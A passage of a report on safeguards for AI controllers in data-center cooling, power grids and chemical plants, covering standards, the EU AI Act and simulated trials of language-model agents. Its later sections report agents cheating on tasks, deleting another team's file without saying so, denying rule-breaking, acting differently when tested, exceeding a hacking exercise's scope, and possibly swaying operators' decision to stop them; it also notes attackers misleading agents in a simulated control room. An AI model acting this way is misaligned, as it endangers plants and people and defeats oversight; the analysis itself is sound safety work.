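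The technical report also sorts AI technology into three classes by how well engineers can assure its safety. Existing safety standards can cover the first class, the second needs additional methods, and no adequate methods are known for the third. A small, fixed model with a few inputs is a better candidate for a safety function than a large network that keeps learning. But a technical report contains no binding requirements, so a manufacturer cannot certify a product against it.

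The most direct advice for plant owners is in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with eight other agencies from the United States and six other countries. Operational technology means the computers and devices that control physical equipment. The agencies write that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. They advise owners to consider first whether an established technology would do the job.

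Much of their other advice matches safeguards the live trials used. Owners should test a system away from the plant before connecting it, set thresholds at which control returns to conventional software, and make sure the plant can return to conventional automation or manual operation. Owners should also add the AI's own failures, and ways to bypass or replace it, to their existing safety procedures. Staff should practice checking the AI's output against other evidence, such as a separate vibration sensor, and should keep their manual skills.

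The agencies also recommend limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop. The controllers at Google's data centers and the commercial cooling sites instead issued commands every few minutes without approval. Requiring approval would make much more sense for stopping a chiller for two hours than for a small change in fan speed. No person could have approved anything in time on a grid in the state Spain's was in at 12:33. The agencies acknowledge part of this difficulty, warning that problems can escalate before operators notice them.

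CISA and its partner security agencies are also concerned that attackers could manipulate an AI system into bypassing safety measures. They prefer designs in which the plant sends data out to the AI without giving the AI permanent access to the control network. This suits a program that only gives advice, but a cloud program that writes setpoints needs a path back into the plant, so the plant's interlocks should not accept commands from that path. The guidance is voluntary, and the agencies note that most international AI standards still suit office computing better than industrial control.

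### The EU's rules for safety components

The EU's AI Act will be binding, but most of its rules for infrastructure do not apply yet. The Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component used to run road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or supplies of electricity, gas, water or heat. The rules for these systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them. Cooley (2026) reports that this regulation came into force on 27 July 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, lists the new dates as 2 December 2027 for these systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as machinery.

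The delay is partly due to missing technical standards. A company that follows the EU's harmonized standards is presumed to comply with the corresponding rules. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared.

High-risk systems will have to meet requirements for risk management, record-keeping, accuracy and human oversight. People must be able to interrupt them so that they stop in a safe state, which for a server room or a power grid would normally mean that another controller takes over.

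Many learning controllers may fall outside these rules. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's summary of the European Commission's draft guidelines, explains that a safety component must directly protect the infrastructure from physical harm, which excludes systems that only optimize performance, efficiency or cost. An AI system that controls fire alarms in a cloud-computing center would be high-risk, but one that forecasts electricity demand would not be if separate systems handle the core safety functions. The organization using the system must also have been designated a critical entity by its government.

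Another law firm's summary, SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, describes a wider scope, in which a system can also be a safety component if its failure would endanger health, safety or property, whatever its purpose. A program that saves energy by stopping chillers might qualify, because a bad decision could destroy servers. The owner's best counterargument would be that independent interlocks and a fallback controller prevent such harm if the program fails. Good protection layers could therefore take a controller out of the Act's strictest category, which is reasonable if someone checks that the layers are independent.

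Systems already in use before December 2027 are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but public authorities must make theirs comply by August 2030. It is unclear how this exemption would apply to a controller that retrains every day or whose owner gradually widens its operating range.

### Hazards that nobody foresaw

Interlocks protect only against hazards that someone thought of, because engineers choose them by listing what could go wrong. The defense plans in Spain and Portugal could not stop a collapse caused by high voltage, the first in Europe. The President's Commission found that the US nuclear regulator had concentrated on large breaks in the cooling system before Three Mile Island, where the accident began with a small leak. A learning controller makes this limitation more serious because it can combine settings in ways that no engineer considered and no previous controller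 has used.

This objection is weaker for interlocks that respond to a physical condition. A high-pressure switch on a chiller's condenser will stop the machine whether the pressure rose because of a dirty cooling tower, a failed fan or a setpoint that only an optimizer would choose. Engineers need to list only the ways a chiller can be damaged, which are far fewer than the events that could lead to the damage. For a familiar machine with a long accident history, that list may be nearly complete.

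The objection remains strong where no single reading reveals the danger. A controller can wear out a compressor by starting it too often while every temperature and pressure stays normal. Interlocks can also cause harm in combination. In Spain, many generators had protection settings that departed from the requirements or did not suit the grid's needs. Disconnecting protected each of these generators from high voltage but raised the voltage for the rest. More interlocks of the same kind would not have helped, because the hazard came from their interaction.

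Engineers can reduce the risk from unforeseen combinations by keeping the learning controller close to conditions in which the plant has already operated, as Google did. Whenever they widen the range, they should repeat the hazard study for the new settings, including what happens if several interlocks act at once. They can also investigate every interlock trip as a possible sign of a hazard missing from the list. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* reports that the panel recommended better monitoring and closer data sharing between the companies that run and supply the grid, since a local problem had spread to two countries before anyone could respond.

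## Language-model agents as plant operators: early tests and what carries over

A language model learns from text that describes far more machines, faults and accidents than any one engineer has worked with, so it might recognize a hazard that a plant's hazard list omits. It can also suggest an action without first experimenting on the plant. Agents are language models that can call software tools and carry out a task over many steps. Researchers have begun to test them as supervisors of buildings, data centers, power grids and chemical plants. Nearly all of these tests have used simulators.

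### What the models control

In the simplest arrangement, the model writes setpoints. *ThermoLLM* (2026) describes a model that plans heating and cooling setpoints for five zones of a simulated building over the next 75 minutes. The controller applies only the first 15 minutes of each plan before the model generates a new one, much as in model-predictive control. Ordinary code rejects any plan that has missing values or breaks a constraint, and keeps the fallback setpoints within the permitted bounds.

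*Office-in-the-Loop*, by Sawada, Mizuno and colleagues, describes Mitsubishi Electric's trial of a similar arrangement in a real office. The model received sensor readings, a heat map of the room and the occupants' comments, and chose the temperature setpoints. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems*, a review of 66 studies by Neubauer, Hong and colleagues (2026), reports that it cut energy use by 47.9% over about seven and a half weeks. The trial provides little evidence about irreversible harm, because people stayed involved in the decisions and an office that gets too warm soon recovers.

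The review classifies none of the 66 studies as ready for routine use. Of the 15 on control, 12 used only simulation. One paper was presented as a field study of a hospital's chillers, but according to its methods section, the team ran the tests in a simulator. The most common models in the review were GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are now several generations old, so the review is a better guide to the evidence than to what current models can do. The review also concludes that telling a model in a prompt to respect a limit cannot enforce the limit, and this conclusion depends less on the model's age.

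A language model can also help build the controller instead of acting as one. In *DCoPilot* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes the reward function for a data center's cooling, and a second neural network produces a policy to match the current servers and temperature limits. In simulation, the temperature was outside its permitted band by less than 0.2 °C on average in every type of task, compared with 0.77 to 8.78 °C for the alternatives. But an average of 0.1 °C over a day could mean that the temperature was 12 °C outside the band for 12 minutes. One advantage of this approach is that engineers can read the reward function before anyone uses it, though they can't read the resulting policy in the same way.

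The case for letting a language model control equipment directly is weaker. *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2025) reports that a model performed about as well as a PID loop, but sometimes failed to follow instructions and approximated the process equations too crudely. A PID loop is much cheaper, and an engineer can predict what it will do.

Most grid agents call conventional software to do the calculations. *GridMind* (2025), which is unrelated to the Chinese voltage-control project with a similar name, takes every number from such software. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) gives an example in which a GPT-4o agent disconnects a line, and the voltage at two points rises to 7% and 9% above nominal, outside the 5% limit. The agent lowers the generators' setpoints, recalculates the power flows and finds no remaining violations. That calculation doesn't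 show whether the grid meets the N-1 rule.

*Grid-Agent* (2025) first tries each action in a copy of the simulated grid and automatically reverses actions that fail. Reversal is always possible in a simulator, but on a real grid an overloaded line might disconnect before the agent could reverse the action. *TwinGridShield* (2026) therefore proposes that fixed software calculate the physical consequences of every action before the agent may take it, since even a correctly written command can overload a line.

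### A simulated chemical plant

*Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (Alhazmi, 2026) provides the most detailed measurements. Alhazmi, who works for the Saudi chemical company SABIC, used the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulation based on a real chemical plant. Basic control loops ran the simulated plant, and a language model supervised them. Software called the model when an alarm sounded and at regular intervals, up to 12 times in a 48-hour episode.

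The model could change a setpoint within limits, switch on protective control loops that engineers had already designed, run an approved procedure, do nothing, or order a shutdown. It could not command a valve. Before an action took effect, a separate program compared it with fixed limits. If the action changed a setpoint or switched on a control loop, the program also simulated the next six hours.

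Alhazmi tested each model in 13 situations, three times each. The basic loops could handle five of the situations alone. In another five, a disturbance would make an interlock shut the plant down. The last three required a product change that the basic loops could not manage.

| Supervision | Episodes within all safety limits | Shutdowns by interlocks | Model cost per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (basic loops only) | 24 of 39 | 15 | – |
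| Protective loops always on | 39 of 39 | 0 | – |
| Claude Sonnet-5, high reasoning effort | 39 of 39 | 0 | $2.32 |
| Claude Sonnet-5, low reasoning effort | 38 of 39 | 1 | $1.31 |
| GLM-5.2 | 37 of 39 | 2 | $0.67 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39 of 39 | 0 | $0.07 |

These are good results for models with no training on the plant. But leaving the protective loops on worked as well as the best models, as did a fixed table of rules that switched the loops on in response to alarms. The test therefore shows that a model can choose well from remedies that engineers have prepared. It doesn't cover emergencies that lack a prepared remedy, where a general agent would be most valuable.

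The sample is also small. Even if all 39 episodes were independent, a perfect score would be consistent with a failure rate as high as 7%. The three runs of each situation differed only in measurement noise, so it may be fairer to count 13 situations, which would raise that figure to about 21%.

The models intervened in 42 of the 60 episodes that needed no correction. In 41 of those 42, this did no serious harm. In the other, GLM-5.2 misdiagnosed a passing disturbance as a combination of faults, and its corrections drained a vessel until an interlock stopped the plant.

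Together, the four versions prevented at least 58 of the 60 shutdowns that would have happened under the basic loops, and caused one shutdown in 60 harmless episodes. If harmless disturbances were about 60 times as common as dangerous ones, the models would cause roughly as many shutdowns as they prevented. One shutdown is too few to estimate this ratio well, but many plants probably have far more harmless disturbances than dangerous ones, so needless interventions deserve as much study as those that prevent shutdowns.

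Alhazmi also removed the checks on Sonnet-5's actions, and the model still kept the plant within its limits in all 39 episodes. Alhazmi concludes that the good decisions were the model's own. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of how well the checks would stop a bad decision, because they had almost nothing to stop. In the main run with Sonnet-5, the simulated check never rejected an action. In the three episodes that ended in a shutdown, every action the models applied had passed the checks. In GLM-5.2's two failures, the harm came from a series of actions that each looked acceptable alone.

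Small differences in the model's input had large effects. One summary listed the product's target and measured compositions but not the gap between them. Given this summary in one situation, Sonnet-5 did nothing in all three runs, and the product ended up 13.6 percentage points off target. When the summary also stated the gap, the model corrected it every time.

### Where a general agent could be safer

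Sonnet-5 identified the true cause in all 15 of the dangerous episodes, while the table of rules did so in only two. The scoring was generous, because a correct diagnosis at any of the model's calls counted. A program that guessed at random among the 12 possible diagnoses on 12 calls would be right at least once in about 65% of episodes, if each episode had one correct answer. But it would be very unlikely to succeed in all 15, so the results are evidence that the model could interpret conflicting readings.

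A correct diagnosis matters because it can lead to a repair. The learning program at the two commercial cooling sites exploited a disagreement between two temperature sensors, but could not ask which one was wrong. An agent that could read the maintenance log and ask a technician for a separate measurement might find out. Alhazmi did not test this, because the simulated disturbances included no faulty sensors. Neubauer and colleagues describe a model whose accuracy at detecting faults in air-handling units rose from 29.5% to nearly 100% after training on examples, but it needed separate training for chillers.

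General knowledge could also help identify the constraints that managers at those sites had trouble listing in advance. A language model could read an unfinished list, the equipment manuals and past accident reports, and suggest what was missing from the list. It could do this without being connected to the plant, so a bad suggestion would waste some of an engineer's time rather than damage a chiller.

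A general agent may cope better with changed conditions too. *Toward Self-Adaptive Physical AI* (Kaushik, Tan and Yu, 2026) tested agents based on GPT-5.6 Luna, which managed a simulated wheat field for 241 days. Fertilizer can't be removed from the soil, so ordinary code checked each amount before the agents applied it. The agents did about as well as a reinforcement learner under its training conditions, and much better with different weather and soil. The learner was a weak baseline because it had trained on one location and one year's weather, but many controllers in industrial plants also learn from a narrow range of conditions.

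Explanations are a less certain advantage. *LC-Opt* used a language model to explain the actions of a learned liquid-cooling controller. Some explanations identified a plausible physical reason, while others drew conclusions without accounting for all the values the controller had chosen. Even a convincing explanation may not describe why the controller acted, because the language model is a separate program interpreting the controller's output. Explanations are most useful when they make claims an operator can check, such as that a particular filter has clogged.

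### Cheating and test awareness

Recent tests on computer tasks show that general agents don't always use their knowledge to do the job their operators intended, although the argument for using them assumes they do. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, run by the AI security company Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks across 25 scenarios. Among models it tested in November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. The older Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs, as Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

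In one of Faisal's examples, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. The agent met its target by sacrificing something the target did not protect. An energy optimizer in a plant can do the same with a safety margin that nobody has made a constraint.

These rates can't be converted into accident rates. None of the scenarios Faisal describes involves a pump or a power line, and cheating on a task doesn't necessarily damage anything. The averages also don't show how the cheating is distributed across scenarios. A model that cheated in a fifth of the runs of one scenario and never in the other 24 would average 0.8%. A plant owner would care a great deal whether the plant resembled that one scenario.

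Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, quotes the view that such cheating is a warning about settings where more is at stake. Treating it as a warning is a reasonable precaution, but the cheating rates do not establish how an agent would behave in those settings. It might be more careful when it can see that people could get hurt, or it might cheat more when the task is harder.

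*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, July 2026) reports on tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). All five models cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and most would not admit it when asked. An operator therefore can't rely on asking an agent whether it followed the rules.

Agents may also behave differently when they recognize a test. Anthropic examined Claude Mythos 5.2's internal activity during automated audits and judged that, in 43% of them, the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a choice. The figure was between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic barely estimates how much the behavior changed or in which direction. Without that information, a good test result could overstate or understate how safely the model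 would act in a plant.

Monitoring AI agents is also getting harder. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that developers commonly use one model to review another's actions and written reasoning. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected. They studied AI agents in general. In a plant, physical sensors provide additional evidence because they record what the equipment did, regardless of what the agent writes.

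### What each safeguard assumed about the controller

The learning program at the commercial cooling sites chose 12 settings, predicted their effects over 15 minutes and had no information about the people who could switch it off. Its engineers could rely on these limits without enforcing them. Engineers using a general agent would have to impose these limits deliberately or find a safeguard that doesn't need them.

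Limits on commands worked because the program could affect the plant only through those 12 settings. An agent that can run code, browse the web or send email has no short list of settings to limit. It can also act through people, for example by asking a technician to close a valve. To address this, Alhazmi gave the models a fixed menu of actions. This works however capable the model is, as long as the menu is its only way to affect the plant.

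An incident during AISI's testing illustrates the risk of wider access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of a simulated hacking exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organizations. The testers had deliberately given it internet access, and Anthropic's usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. The rate is therefore not evidence of how often a model supervising a chiller would exceed its scope, but a model without an internet connection could not have reached those organizations.

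The uncertainty check depended on ten networks that tended to disagree in unfamiliar conditions. A language model doesn't come with a comparable measure. Engineers could ask it the same question several times and distrust it when the answers differ, and Neubauer and colleagues cite a building system whose recommendations varied between runs. But identical answers could still all be wrong, especially if they rest on the same faulty reading. A separate checking program that uses that reading has the same weakness. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (2026) points out that none of the earlier work it reviews had tested what happens when a grid agent and its safety check share corrupted evidence.

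The cooling program also received only numbers, so nobody could mislead it with words. Language-model agents read alarms, documents and messages, any of which might contain false information or unauthorized instructions. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* cites a test in which people playing attackers got teams of agents in a simulated nuclear control room to lose critical safety functions. Fixed limits on actions are useful because they still apply when an agent has been misled.

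In principle, a fallback controller carries over well to general agents, because the Simplex architecture's guarantee holds for any complex controller. But the agent must be unable to change the fallback controller or the logic that switches to it. A program that only writes setpoints meets this condition automatically, but an agent that also maintains the plant's software might not.

In an emergency, an agent may also have no suitable controller to fall back on. The cooling sites could return to conventional rules because those rules normally ran the plant well. Alhazmi's models took over when the basic loops were failing. In the 15 dangerous episodes, handing control back before the models had switched on any protective loops would have led to a shutdown. Engineers who want to use an agent in emergencies therefore need a fallback designed for emergencies, such as the protective loops.

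Operator overrides were designed for controllers that would not anticipate them. But a general agent can reason about its operators, as in the off-switch game. It can also influence their decision to stop it, because they may learn about the plant mainly from its reports. Operators therefore need independent readings of the plant, as official guidance already advises, and a switch that works without the agent's cooperation.

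There is often time for a person to approve an action before it takes effect. In one of Alhazmi's episodes, the first alarm came 2.9 hours after the start, and with only the basic control loops the plant would have shut down at around six hours. The model's action took effect three minutes after the alarm. An operator could have spent an hour reviewing the proposal and still had about two hours left. The experiment ran without human approval, but a plant where disturbances develop this slowly can still require it.

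Expanding a controller's authority in stages assumes that its behavior at one stage predicts its behavior at the next. This was already doubtful for cooling programs that retrained every day. A general agent might also behave well because it recognizes that it is in a trial. This is especially easy to recognize in shadow mode, because the agent can see that the plant doesn't follow its commands. The developer may also replace the model every few months, and each new version would have to build its own safety record.

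Independent interlocks rely on the fewest assumptions. A pressure switch works the same way whatever controls the plant, and it doesn't depend on reports that could be misread, but the agent must not have permission to change its settings. How often the switch trips still depends on the agent. When GLM-5.2 drained the vessel in the simulated plant, the interlock worked, but the plant still stopped because of a disturbance that would have passed without intervention.
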